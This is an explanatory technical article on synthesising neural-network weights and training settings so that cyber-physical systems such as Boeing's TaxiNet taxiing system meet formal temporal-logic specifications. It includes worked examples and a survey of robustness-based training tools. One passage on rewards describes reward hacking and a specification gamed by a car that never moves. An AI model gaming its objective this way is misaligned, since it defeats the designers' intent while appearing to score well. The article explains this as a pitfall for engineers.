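# Property-directed synthesis of model weights and training settings from system-level specifications

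## What it means to choose a model by a system-level property

Property-directed synthesis is a way of building machine-learning models that starts from a requirement on a whole machine and looks for a model that makes the machine meet it. The requirement, called a system-level specification, states precisely what the system, including the model, must do in its environment, such as keep an aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline or stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. Property-directed synthesis uses the specification to help choose which model to build, whereas engineers usually use one later, to test a model already trained to be accurate on a data set. The idea belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with mathematical specification and proof, and specifically to work on cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls something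 physical.

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, includes all the parts of the problem. Boeing built it to steer an aircraft along a runway, for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

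The network and the controller are components, parts of the system that one could study alone. They run in a closed loop, because the steering command moves the aircraft and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. The size of the network's error on a single image is therefore a poor guide to how well the system steers. An estimate that is half a metre out for one image may do no harm, because the next estimate corrects it, while a smaller error that is always in the same direction can steadily carry the aircraft to one side.

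A scenario is one full setting of the conditions outside the designer's control. Fremont and colleagues described a TaxiNet scenario with six numbers: two for where the aircraft starts, one for its heading, and one each for cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The environment model is the set of scenarios the designer assumes, or a probability distribution over them. In their model, the time of day was equally likely to be anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm, it rained in a third of scenarios, and the aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline already violates the 1.5 m limit, so for these scenarios they weakened the property to require that the aircraft come within 1.5 m within ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

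The weights, also called model parameters, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they determine how the aircraft steers. The training settings, or hyperparameters, are choices the designer makes before training starts, such as the algorithm, the learning rate or the amount of data. They affect the steering only indirectly, by shaping the training that produces the weights. Trying a new value for a weight can take little computation, while trying a new training setting requires a training run.

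### Testing, falsification and synthesis

Write θ for whatever the designer chooses (weights, settings or both), e for a scenario, and φ for the property. Testing takes one θ and one e, runs the system and checks whether the run satisfies φ. Falsification keeps θ as it is and hunts for an e in which the run violates φ; such an e is a counterexample. If the hunt finds nothing, the designer has learned something but has no proof, unless the search covered every scenario in the environment model. Covering them all is the job of a verifier, a program that either proves a property over a whole set of cases or fails to prove it. Synthesis frees θ as well:

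*There exists a θ such that, for all e in the environment model, the run of the system with θ in e satisfies φ.*

Each candidate θ therefore brings a whole verification problem with it, and that is most of what makes synthesis hard.

In *SMLP*, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) decide which quantities belong under "there exists" and which under "for all" by who sets the value, and when. SMLP is a software tool for exploring engineering designs, which Intel has used on analog hardware. A knob is a quantity that the designer sets before the system goes into operation, and an input is a quantity that the environment sets while the system operates. Knobs go under "there exists" and inputs under "for all". If every quantity is an input, the problem is verification in the usual sense. If every quantity is a knob, it is optimisation, and if some are knobs and the rest are inputs, it is synthesis.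 The same quantity can be classified differently depending on the job. For example, tyre grip is an input for someone writing a car's software, but partly a knob for someone buying the tyres.

Synthesis is easy to confuse with a weaker question. The tool's user manual, *SMLP* (2024), describes a separate mode for each. In "query" mode, the tool looks for a knob setting and an input that together meet a condition. Only one such pair has to exist, so one good run in a favorable scenario is enough, such as a successful demonstration of a self-driving car. In "synthesize" mode, the knob setting has to work for every legal input.

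The formula at the centre of SMLP adds one more demand. Slightly simplified in notation, with p for the knobs, x for the inputs, y for the outputs and M for the model, it reads:

*∃p [ allowed(p) ∧ ∀p′, x, y : ( near(p, p′) ∧ M(p′, x) = y ) → condition(p′, x, y) ]*

The condition must hold at the chosen setting p and at every setting p′ within a user-defined radius of it. Brauße and colleagues call such a p stable. They want stability because manufactured devices never match the design exactly, and they age and warm up. Their solver proposes candidates and, when it finds a counterexample to one, rules out the region around it. It can also establish, up to a stated numerical precision, that no solution exists, which trial and error cannot do.

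In SMLP, M is a learned model of the hardware, which the tool fits to simulated or measured samples, and the knobs are design values that go into M alongside the inputs. A proof about M applies to the hardware only as far as M matches it, so the tool takes new samples around the solution and refits M. Choosing weights has the same logical form, but this setup does not carry over directly because the knobs are then the network's own weights, and there are usually a great many of them.

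### A car that brakes

A small invented example, which can be checked by hand, shows the difference between the questions. A car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. Its learned component estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the controller brakes fully when the estimate falls to 40 m and keeps braking until the car stops. Suppose the estimate is always w times the true distance, so that the model has a single weight, w, and is perfectly accurate when w = 1. The specification has two parts. The car must stop at least 2 m short of the obstacle, and it must stop at most 30 m short, because stopping far too early is a nuisance and a hazard to whoever is behind. The scenario is the road surface, which sets the braking deceleration a between 5 m/s² (wet) and 8 m/s² (dry).

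The controller brakes when w times the true distance equals 40, that is, at a true distance of 40/w metres. A car at speed v needs v²/2a metres to stop, here 200/a. The gap that remains is

*gap = 40/w − 200/a,*

and the specification says that this must lie between 2 and 30. On a dry road the car needs 25 m to stop and on a wet road 40 m. So the accurate model, which brakes at 40 m, stops with its bumper against the obstacle when the road is wet. It misses the requirement by 2 m.

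The gap is smallest on the wettest road and largest on the driest, so only those two need checking. The wet road requires 40/w − 40 ≥ 2, which gives w ≤ 40/42, or about 0.952. The dry road requires 40/w − 25 ≤ 30, which gives w ≥ 40/55, or about 0.727. Any w between those two values passes in every scenario. The last column of the table adds a slicker road, on which the car can brake at only 3.5 m/s² and needs about 57.1 m to stop.

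| w | True distance when braking starts | Gap, dry (8 m/s²) | Gap, wet (5 m/s²) | Gap, slick (3.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 15 m | 0 m | −17.1 m |
| 40/42 ≈ 0.952 | 42 m | 17 m | 2 m | −15.1 m |
| 0.8 | 50 m | 25 m | 10 m | −7.1 m |
| 40/55 ≈ 0.727 | 55 m | 30 m | 15 m | −2.1 m |
| 0.7 | 57.1 m | 32.1 m | 17.1 m | 0 m |

A negative gap means a collision. Once the environment model includes the slick road, no value of w meets the specification. Changing w moves every gap by the same amount, so the gaps on the dry and slick roads always differ by 32.1 m, but the specification allows gaps only within a 28 m range.

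Each road has values of w that work, about 0.46 to 0.68 on the slick road and about 0.73 to 1.48 on the dry one, but no single w works on both. A model that ships with fixed weights needs one w that works in every scenario, so it isn't enough for each scenario to have a suitable w of its own. The result "no w passes" is about this one-weight family of models, and a designer who gets it can enlarge the family. For example, a model that detects the road surface and scales its estimate accordingly would have a different effective w on each road. She can also relax the 30 m limit, or keep the car off roads on which it cannot brake at 3.8 m/s² or better.

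SMLP's stability requirement can be applied here too. The value 40/42 only just passes, and a slight increase in w would break the property. If the designer wants every w within 0.05 of her choice to pass as well, she has to choose a w between about 0.78 and 0.90. A w of 0.8 qualifies, and it leaves 5 m to spare on the dry road and 8 m on the wet one. The distance by which a run falls inside or outside its limits is called the satisfaction margin.

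### Sampled scenarios, all scenarios, and failure rates

The braking car is so simple that testing it on two roads is enough to cover all of them. In most systems, nobody knows beforehand which scenarios are the worst, and random tests can miss them. Suppose braking is equally likely to take any value from 5 to 8 m/s². The accurate model, w = 1, fails only when braking drops below about 5.26 m/s², which happens in 8.8% of scenarios. Ten random trials would all pass about 40% of the time, so a designer who relied on them could accept an unsafe model.

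Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, define the two standards separately. The full synthesis problem is to find parameters such that the system's motion satisfies the specification from every starting state in a given set. When the specification holds only for a finite number of sampled starting states, they call it "empirically satisfied". Their method first uses a gradient-based search to find parameters that pass on samples. A separate program then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach and compares that set with the specification. In one test case, a quadrotor must never rise above 1.4 m and must stay above 0.9 m after the first second, and the search chooses the masses of its body and rotors together with the controller's gains.

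They relax "for all" slightly during the search, though the final check still covers the whole set. Maximising the satisfaction margin in the single worst scenario would be ideal, but an optimiser that learns from only a few extreme samples at a time is unstable. They instead maximise the margin that all but 5% of the samples exceed.

In other work the concession is part of the question. The probabilistic version of synthesis puts a distribution over scenarios and a tolerated failure rate δ in place of "for all":

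*There exists a θ such that the probability, over scenarios e, that the run with θ in e violates φ is at most δ.*

Allowing some failures changes the results for the braking car considerably. With braking spread evenly between 5 and 8 m/s², the accurate model passes at a tolerance of 10% but fails at 5%. With braking spread evenly between 3.5 and 8 m/s², no w passes in every scenario, but w = 40/55 fails in only 6.1% of them, the lowest rate of any w, compared with 39% for the accurate model. A designer who can accept failure in 10% of scenarios could therefore use w = 40/55, though that tolerance would be far too high for an obstacle on a road.

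The failure rate depends on the distribution of conditions as much as on the model. In a town where it always rains and braking never gets above 5.2, the accurate model fails every time, even though the model and the car are the same. In more than 4,000 simulated runs of TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues found that the original system met the weakened property in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates also depend on their mixture of daylight hours, clouds and starting positions, so they would be different at an airport with gloomier mornings.

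### Accuracy and safety

In the braking example (on the original range, from 5 to 8), every w that passes gives a model that underestimates the distance by between 5% and 27%, and the system is safe because of this error. The size of the error alone does not show whether the system is safe. Models with w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 are both off by 10%, so an ordinary accuracy score for relative error would rank them equally, but on the wet road the vehicle stops 4.4 m short of the obstacle with the first model and hits it with the second.

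The fault here arguably lies with the controller. With an accurate model and a braking threshold of 50 m instead of 40, the car behaves exactly as it does with w = 0.8, because only the ratio of the threshold to w enters the formula. Changing the threshold may well be better engineering, since other parts of the car may need the true distance. But the specification constrains the components jointly and does not determine which of them should change. If the controller is already fixed, perhaps because another team certified it, the most accurate model is the wrong one to install.

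Making a model more accurate can make some systems safer. One can test whether this is true of a given system by replacing the model's estimates with the true values and rerunning the failures. Fremont and colleagues did this with TaxiNet. They gave the controller the aircraft's actual position and heading in the counterexamples they had found, and the system satisfied the property every time. They concluded that the network's mispredictions had caused all of those failures, and retraining the network did reduce them. The same experiment on the braking car amounts to setting w = 1, and the car still fails on the wet road. Better estimates could therefore help TaxiNet, at least in the scenarios tried, but would not help the braking car.

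### Where the idea came from

Design parameters were being chosen to make a property provably hold before the method was applied to neural networks. *Using HyTech to synthesize control parameters for a steam boiler* (Henzinger and Wong Toi, 1996) models a boiler and its controller as a hybrid system, in which continuous quantities evolve smoothly while the controller jumps between discrete modes. The HyTech tool automatically derived constraints on the control parameters that guarantee the boiler's safety, which are more useful than a single good value. The guarantee holds for two simplified linear models of the boiler, whose real behaviour is nonlinear. The less simplified model allowed a more efficient controller.

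Exact methods of this kind struggle as systems grow. Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans (2009), in *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models*, traded some certainty for speed. Their algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes and simulates the system at one point in each. It then estimates the paths for the rest of the box from how strongly the simulated path responds to small parameter changes. A box counts as safe if all its paths avoid the bad states, and unsafe if they all end up in them. Other boxes are uncertain, and the algorithm keeps splitting them until the pieces fall below a chosen size. The estimates come with a measure of their error, but they are not guaranteed to be conservative. Donzé and colleagues tried the method on a model of a quadrotor helicopter that had to avoid obstacles and keep a minimum height over unknown terrain.

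They counted the system's starting state as a parameter, so their map does not itself separate knobs from inputs. For the braking car, the map would have w on one axis and braking on the other, with a safe region in it. A designer would then look for a value of w whose entire line across the map, from the slickest road to the driest, stays inside that region.

None of this work involved machine learning. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argued for extending it to machine learning in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (first version July 2016, revised 2017). A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to check. They pointed out that nobody knows how to write down the property for a component that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and advised specifying the "end-to-end behavior" of the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that a car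 keep a minimum distance from other objects is easy to state precisely without mentioning images or networks. To build the learned component, they proposed formal inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes a candidate, a falsifier returns counterexamples, and the learner tries again.

They were cautious about how far this would go. Verification is undecidable for most systems of this kind, so no algorithm can settle every case, and an environment such as city traffic may be impossible to model fully. For autonomous driving they thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to synthesise a system that is correct by construction, and they also wanted checks during operation and a simple, verified backup. They warned against the usual way of handling an uncertain environment, assuming more behaviours than can really occur. This produces false alarms in verification, and its effect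 on synthesis can be worse. In the braking car example, if the slick road never occurs, adding it to the environment model out of caution leaves the designer with no model at all.

Seshia also helped develop VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) presented in *VERIFAI*. Given a simulator, the system's code, an environment model and a property, the toolkit searches for simulation settings that either violate or satisfy the property. These settings can include environmental conditions, the parameters of a learned model and the settings used to train it. In the February 2019 preprint, Dreossi and colleagues credit Donzé and colleagues with earlier property-directed synthesis for hybrid systems and say only that VerifAI can use such results. In the conference version, published the same year, they call their work the first to apply these ideas to training hyperparameters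 and the parameters of machine-learning models.

That claim of priority is their own, and it rests on a small demonstration in which a simulated car had to learn to climb a hill. The claim also covers less than the older work on hybrid systems aimed to cover. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box that it can run but not inspect, so "for all scenarios" in practice means all the scenarios the search tried.

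## Scoring a model's behaviour against a property

Suppose a designer slightly changes one weight in TaxiNet's network and reruns the simulator. The aircraft leaves the 1.5 m band both before and after the change, so both runs fail and she can't tell whether the change helped. This happens with most small changes to a failing model, because a yes/no verdict is constant over large regions of possible weights and jumps at their edges, which gives a search no slope to follow. The size of the failure, however, does vary. On the wet road, the braking car misses its 2 m requirement by 2 m when w = 1 and by about 15 m when w = 1.5. From those two numbers alone, the designer can tell that w should come down.

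The number is easy to find for the braking car because its specification is a range for a single distance. Most specifications also involve time and combine several requirements. Writing them in temporal logic lets a program score any of them by the same few rules.

### Temporal logic and the satisfaction margin

Temporal logics are formal languages for properties over time. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, starts from statements that are true or false at each moment and combines them with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must eventually visit the break room. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the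 operators, so that "eventually" can become "within ten seconds". Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, keeps the time limits and builds formulas from comparisons on measured quantities, such as "the distance is at most 1.5".

The comparisons make a score possible, because a comparison can hold narrowly or comfortably. The score is again the satisfaction margin, which the literature calls robustness. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, list a rule for each operator:

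| Formula | Holds when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| q > c | the quantity q is above c now | q − c |
| not φ | φ fails | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two margins |
| □[a,b] φ ("always") | φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now | the smallest margin of φ in that window |
| ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some moment in that window | the largest margin of φ in that window |
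| φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some moment in that window, and φ holds up to then | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ψ's margin then and φ's worst margin so far; the largest of these |

A positive margin means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means that the run violates it. An operator without a window covers the rest of the run.

If d is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, Boeing's requirement is □(|d| ≤ 1.5). The weaker version for aircraft that start off the centreline is ◇[0,10] □(|d| ≤ 1.5), which means that the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. Swapping the operators gives □◇[0,10](|d| ≤ 1.5), which an aircraft could satisfy while repeatedly drifting beyond 1.5 m, as long as it never stayed out for more than ten seconds at a time.

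Here is an invented run, sampled every two seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline (m) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 − distance | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Smallest value from here on | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The third row gives the margin of the comparison at each moment. The margin of "always within 1.5 m" is the smallest number in that row, −2.5 m, and the run fails because the aircraft starts too far from the centreline. For the weaker property, the fourth row gives the margin of "always" counted from each moment onwards, and the margin of "eventually within ten seconds" is the largest of those values from 0 to 10 s. That is 0.2 m, so the run narrowly passes. The margin is this small because the aircraft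 enters the band by 4 s but then overshoots the centreline and swings out to 1.3 m at 10 s. If it had reached 1.7 m, the margin would have been −0.2 m and the run would have failed, even with the aircraft back in the band two seconds later.

The margin covers only the sampled moments. If the aircraft reached 1.6 m at 9 s, this table would not show it. Beaudin and colleagues point out that coarser time steps make it easier to satisfy safety requirements, because they skip some possible violations, and harder to satisfy requirements to reach something, because they skip some possible successes.

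### Turning the margin into a training loss

To train weights on the margin, a program first rolls out the closed loop. It starts the simulator in scenario e, feeds the first observation to the model, passes the model's output to the controller, advances the simulated machine by one time step and repeats until the run ends. It then computes the margin ρ(θ, e) of the whole run. A common loss is

*L(θ) = average over scenarios e of max(0, m − ρ(θ, e)),*

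where m is a margin the designer wants to have in hand. A run that clears m adds nothing to the loss. Palanques-Tost, Krasowski and colleagues (2025), in *STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control*, use this loss with m = 0 (and a sum in place of the average), so that comfortable runs cannot offset violations. A plain average of margins would allow that. One run at +3 and another at −1 average to +1, although half of the runs fail.

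The program then works backwards through the same computation. With xₖ for the state of the system at step k, the chain rule gives

*dρ/dθ = Σₖ (∂ρ/∂xₖ) · (dxₖ/dθ).*

The first factor describes how the margin changes with the state at step k. The second describes how that state changes with the weights, and it includes the effects of every earlier step, because a small steering change at 2 s moves the aircraft at 10 s. Deep-learning software can compute the product automatically if every part of the loop is differentiable, including the simulated physics. For TaxiNet, this would include the program that draws the camera images. If the simulator is not differentiable, engineers can still use the margin as the score in a black-box search.

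The minimum and maximum cause their own trouble. Each picks out one value, so in the invented run the weaker property's margin depends only on the distance at 10 s, and its gradient with respect to every other sample is zero. After a small update the worst moment may be a different one, and the gradient jumps. Many programs therefore use a smooth substitute. One that Leung and colleagues offer for the minimum of n margins r₁ to rₙ is

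*smin(r₁, …, rₙ) = −(1/β) · ln( e^(−βr₁) + … + e^(−βrₙ) ),*

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. Its error follows from two observations. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, e^(−β·min), and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms gives

*min − ln(n)/β ≤ smin ≤ min.*

For the seven samples from 4 s onwards, the true minimum is 0.2. With β = 10, the smooth version is about 0.17, so the error is about 0.03, well within the bound of 0.19. About 72% of the gradient falls on the swing at 10 s and 26% on the sample at 4 s. With β = 1, the smooth version is about −1.28, so a passing run would score as a bad failure. The error can be larger for longer runs. At ten samples a second, a 30-second run has 300 samples, and with β = 10 the error can reach 0.57 m, more than a third of the 1.5 m limit. Programs therefore often start with a small β and raise it during training.

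This smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so for a property built only from "and" and "always", a positive smooth score guarantees that the samples pass. The smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(n)/β, so the guarantee no longer holds when the property includes "eventually". With six possible starting moments and β = 10, "reach and stay" could score above zero on a run that misses by as much as 0.18 m. It is safer to train on the smooth score and then judge the result by the exact one.

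### Software and results

Leung and colleagues' tool, STLCG, made this kind of training convenient. It turns any signal-temporal-logic formula into a computation graph, which deep-learning libraries can differentiate, so the formula can be added to a loss like any other term. It processes the run backwards in time, keeping the smallest value so far for "always" and the largest for "eventually". One demonstration used no network and optimised a robot's path and control inputs directly. The robot had to spend five time steps in each of two boxes and reach a goal without entering a circular region.

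Step-by-step processing is slow on long runs. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) process all the time steps at once in *STLCG++*, using a mask to hide the samples outside each operator's window. On six formulas and runs of up to 512 steps, this cut computing time on a graphics processor by around 95% in one software library and around 85% in another, but memory use grows with the square of the run's length, or its cube for "until". They also found that step-by-step processing distorts another popular smooth minimum, a weighted average, because it softens some samples more than others. The logarithmic formula above does not have this problem.

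An error in the scoring code would corrupt training without any visible sign. To prevent this, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, proved that their smooth margin is sound and its derivative correct, then generated the program automatically from the formal definitions. They report one case study in which a learning process came to satisfy a given constraint.

Palanques-Tost and colleagues trained the weights themselves, for networks that are designs for circuits of interacting molecules. They simulated one network in closed loop with a model of chronic inflammation. The property required that tissue damage eventually fall below a threshold and stay there, and that bacteria never persist for more than 15 hours. They trained on 400 combinations of infection size and immune strength and repeated the training from ten random starting points. Eight of the ten runs satisfied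 the property in at least 90% of the training scenarios, and those eight averaged 99% on a test grid that was a shifted copy of the training grid. In a harder task, the network had to signal lasting imbalances between two changing protein levels but not brief ones. Only four of ten runs succeeded, and those four averaged 94% on the test set. All these results are pass rates on simulated samples. Nobody has proved that the networks satisfy the properties in general, or built the networks yet.

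They used the exact margin so that a positive score meant a pass, and they suspected that its kinks explained the failed runs. Four of the five also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Beaudin and colleagues, which reports that in preliminary experiments smoothing "at best did not improve" the search and sometimes hindered it. Instead, they added a small neural network to the system's equations during training to give the optimiser an easier route, with a penalty that pushed the network back towards zero. The final proof covers the system without the extra network. Even so, the hardest case, a gene network with 18 parameters, succeeded from only one of 12 starting points after extended training, while an enzyme model with 14 parameters succeeded from all 12. One success is enough when a verifier can confirm it, but the failures show that the optimisation can still be difficult with a usable gradient.

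A more successful result with a neural controller did use smoothing. In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated robot that had to reach one region within two seconds and a second region between two and five seconds, avoid two obstacles and keep its acceleration within limits. At each time step, the controller's last layer solves a small optimisation problem. From the accelerations that meet constraints derived from the formula, it picks the one closest to the network's proposal. The gradient passes through this layer too.

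The average margin depended on how strictly the constraints applied. It peaked at about 0.45 when the strictness stayed fixed throughout each run, and at about 0.6 when it could vary during the run. Also scoring whether the optimisation problem stayed solvable raised the peak to about 0.7. In the plots of ten runs after training, several trajectories from the fixed version and from an ordinary network went through an obstacle, while all those from the other two versions satisfied the property. The training objective was an average of margins minus a penalty for large accelerations, and a high average does not rule out collisions. Liu and colleagues prove that the constraints guarantee the property only if the problem is solvable at every step and the controller acts continuously, but their controller acted every tenth of a second.

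Training a model on the margin does not guarantee that it will satisfy the property, and neither does using the margin's gradient to guide a trained model's output. Kapoor and colleagues used the gradient to steer a diffusion model that turns random noise into a robot's path towards satisfying two formulas. Only 52% of the paths satisfied the first formula, and 62.5% satisfied the second.

### Where the margin misleads

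An aircraft that swings out to 1.3 m once and an aircraft that taxis the whole way at 1.3 m have the same margin for "always within 1.5 m", because the minimum depends only on the worst moment. A single faulty reading can therefore determine the score. Smoothing spreads the gradient over several moments but does little to distinguish these runs when β is large. Leung and colleagues suggest an operator that adds up the margins over a window, optionally weighted. This rewards good behaviour throughout the run, but it also changes the property. The values in the third row of the invented run add up to +1.6, so the run would satisfy a requirement that the sum be positive even though it began 2.5 m outside the limit.

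Liu and colleagues combine the minimum with an average of adjusted margins. If the worst margin r is negative, they replace every margin s with r·e^((s−r)/r), which stays negative however large s is. In the invented run r is −2.5, so the margin of 1.2 m at 6 s enters the average as about −0.57. Increasing the margin at any moment still improves the score, but a run that violates the property cannot pass, however many good moments it has.

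Combining margins measured in different units creates a separate problem. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline and within 30 degrees of the runway's direction. A run with 0.2 m and 5 degrees to spare has an overall margin of 0.2, the smaller of the two, so only the distance matters. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the margins become 20 and 5, and only the angle matters. The run still passes, but training would now target the angle instead of the distance. The designer can remove the effect of units by dividing each margin by its limit, which leaves the run with 13% of its distance limit and 17% of its angle limit to spare. Dividing by a positive number never changes whether a run passes, but someone still has to decide whether a tenth of one limit matters as much as a tenth of the other.

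Published specifications often mix scales. Liu and colleagues' score combines distances to target regions, a unitless measure of position relative to each obstacle, and accelerations with a limit of 10. In Beaudin and colleagues' quadrotor test, the quadrotor must hold its height and, from the third second on, keep its vertical speed below 0.1 m/s. The margin for the speed requirement can never exceed 0.1, so the margin for the whole specification can't either, however well the quadrotor holds its height.

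The third weakness is that useless behaviour can satisfy a sensible property. For example, a car that never moves satisfies "always stay at least 2 m from every obstacle". Training on that clause alone pushes the model towards driving less, because staying farther from obstacles raises the score. The remedy is to add a clause that requires progress, such as reaching the destination within five minutes. The quadrotor's specification avoids the same problem by setting a minimum height as well as a ceiling, so a quadrotor that stayed on the ground would violate it.

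In the inflammation experiment, Palanques-Tost and colleagues cut off their trained controller's information about bacteria. The controller still suppressed inflammation and reduced tissue damage, as the first part of the property required, but the infection persisted. A specification that mentioned only tissue damage could have accepted this controller.

"If … then" clauses need care because they hold whenever the "if" part is false. For example, scenarios without pedestrians don't test a rule that a car must brake if a pedestrian steps out. The gene-network specification in Beaudin and colleagues' paper appears to have this problem. They intended one clause to require that when the level of one protein, x₄, is high, another must later fall. As printed, the clause has no "always" in front of it, so it applies only at time zero, when x₄ is at most 0.4, below the trigger level of 0.6. The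 clause therefore holds in every scenario, whatever the network does. This may be only a slip in the printed formula, but a margin would not reveal it, because a clause that holds trivially still has a positive margin.

An optimiser that can change the specification can also satisfy it by weakening it. Kapoor and colleagues' software can adjust a formula's time limits together with the robot's path, and they use this to refine goals that a user has set badly. In their example, the time the robot had to stay in a target region shrank from 68% of the run to 47%, even though the objective rewarded longer windows. This is reasonable for a preference, but the designer should fix the time limits of a safety requirement before the search starts.

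### Rewards and accuracy scores

In reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, designers usually write a reward by hand, adding points for progress and subtracting them for leaving the lane over the course of a run. Manganaris and colleagues argue that formal specifications express complicated tasks more concisely, and that rewards are prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through unwanted behaviour. The parked car is the same kind of failure, so writing the objective in temporal logic does not remove the risk. A clearer advantage is that a temporal-logic property is either satisfied or violated, and this verdict is separate from its score. The designer can therefore change the smoothing, the scaling or the whole training method and still check the finished system against the same formula. A reward total provides no such verdict, so 80 points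 might mean a flawless slow run or a fast one that briefly left the runway.

A loss on component accuracy compares the model's output with a correct answer, one image at a time, so it needs labelled data but no simulator, and every image contributes to the gradient. It does not measure what the machine does next. Palanques-Tost and colleagues chose the margin because it needs no correct answers for the component. Nobody knows what their molecular controller should output at each moment, but doctors can say what should happen to the patient. However, using the margin requires running the whole loop for every update, and when a run fails, its margin does not show which component was at fault.

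## Deriving a requirement on the model from a property of the system

A designer can target the behaviour of the whole system while still using a loss that scores one image at a time. She first works out which network errors the rest of the system can tolerate, then trains or selects a network that makes only those errors. She can then check the network against this requirement using labelled images, without a simulator.

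In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asked, "How do you specify 'a car'?" This difficulty had led him and his colleagues to specify whole systems instead. For an emergency-braking system, he wrote the requirement in one line, □(distance to obstacle > Δ). He also showed two images that the system's network had misclassified, where one mistake was harmless and the other was hazardous. Seshia and colleagues had earlier suggested testing such a component against an approximate specification inferred from behaviour. Deriving the requirement from the system's property instead separates the harmless mistakes from the hazardous ones.

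### The derivation

Write x for the state of the machine, y for the network's output, g for the controller and f for the physics, so that the next state is f(x, g(y)). The designer fixes f and g and treats y as the true value plus an arbitrary error. She then looks for the set R of states from which the machine can stay safe. She starts with every state that satisfies the property, removes those from which no output would keep the machine in the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. For each state in R, the tolerated outputs are

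*T(x) = { y : f(x, g(y)) is in R }.*

If the physics varies between scenarios, an output has to work in all of them. A machine that starts in R stays there as long as every output is in T(x), because each step then ends in R, where the next one starts. This handles "always" properties, but for deadlines the state must also include a clock.

In the braking example, the car must start braking between 42 m and 55 m from the obstacle to meet its limits on both wet and dry roads. The controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 40 m. The estimate must therefore stay above 40 m while the true distance is more than 55 m, and must reach 40 m or less by the time the true distance is 42 m. Once braking starts, the estimate no longer matters, because the car keeps braking until it stops.

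For a model that multiplies the true distance by w, the requirement gives the same range of w as before, from about 0.727 to 0.952. It also applies to other kinds of models. A model that subtracts a fixed 2 m to 15 m from the true distance passes, and so does one that cannot distinguish 100 m from 300 m, provided it behaves properly at shorter distances.

The accurate model still fails, so no limit on the model's error in metres can make this controller safe. If the controller braked at an estimate of 50 m instead, and the estimate updated continuously, any error between −5 m and +8 m would be safe. It is therefore worth checking that the controller is safe with perfect estimates before asking how much error it can tolerate.

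### What TaxiNet's controller tolerates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automated the derivation for TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They required the aircraft to stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction and within 8 m of the centreline, a looser limit than Boeing's 1.5 m. In their coarsest model, position and heading each fall into one of three ranges, so the network has nine possible estimates, and the controller has three commands. They confirmed that the aircraft is safe with perfect estimates. Then they allowed any estimate at any time, marked the failures, and worked backwards to find the estimates that could lead to one. The result is the "weakest assumption", which a network satisfies if and only if the aircraft stays safe with that network installed.

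The table lists the requirement for each state the aircraft can reach in the coarse model. The last column comes from multiplying the network's published rates of position and heading errors, which the model treats as independent.

| Aircraft's true state | Safe commands | Tolerated answers (of 9) | Share of estimates not tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 | 0% |
| Centre, angled left | straight on, right | 6 | 0.2% |
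| Centre, angled right | straight on, left | 6 | 10.4% |
| Left side, straight | straight on, right | 6 | 1.4% |
| Left side, angled left | right | 3 | 2.9% |
| Right side, straight | straight on, left | 6 | 12.1% |
| Right side, angled right | left | 3 | 25.7% |

An aircraft on the right and pointing further right has to turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates produce that command. These are the correct estimate, one that wrongly puts the aircraft in the centre but has the correct heading, and one that wrongly has it pointing straight but has the correct position. Even so, the network produces an unsafe estimate about a quarter of the time in this state, which is one of the two with the least room for error.

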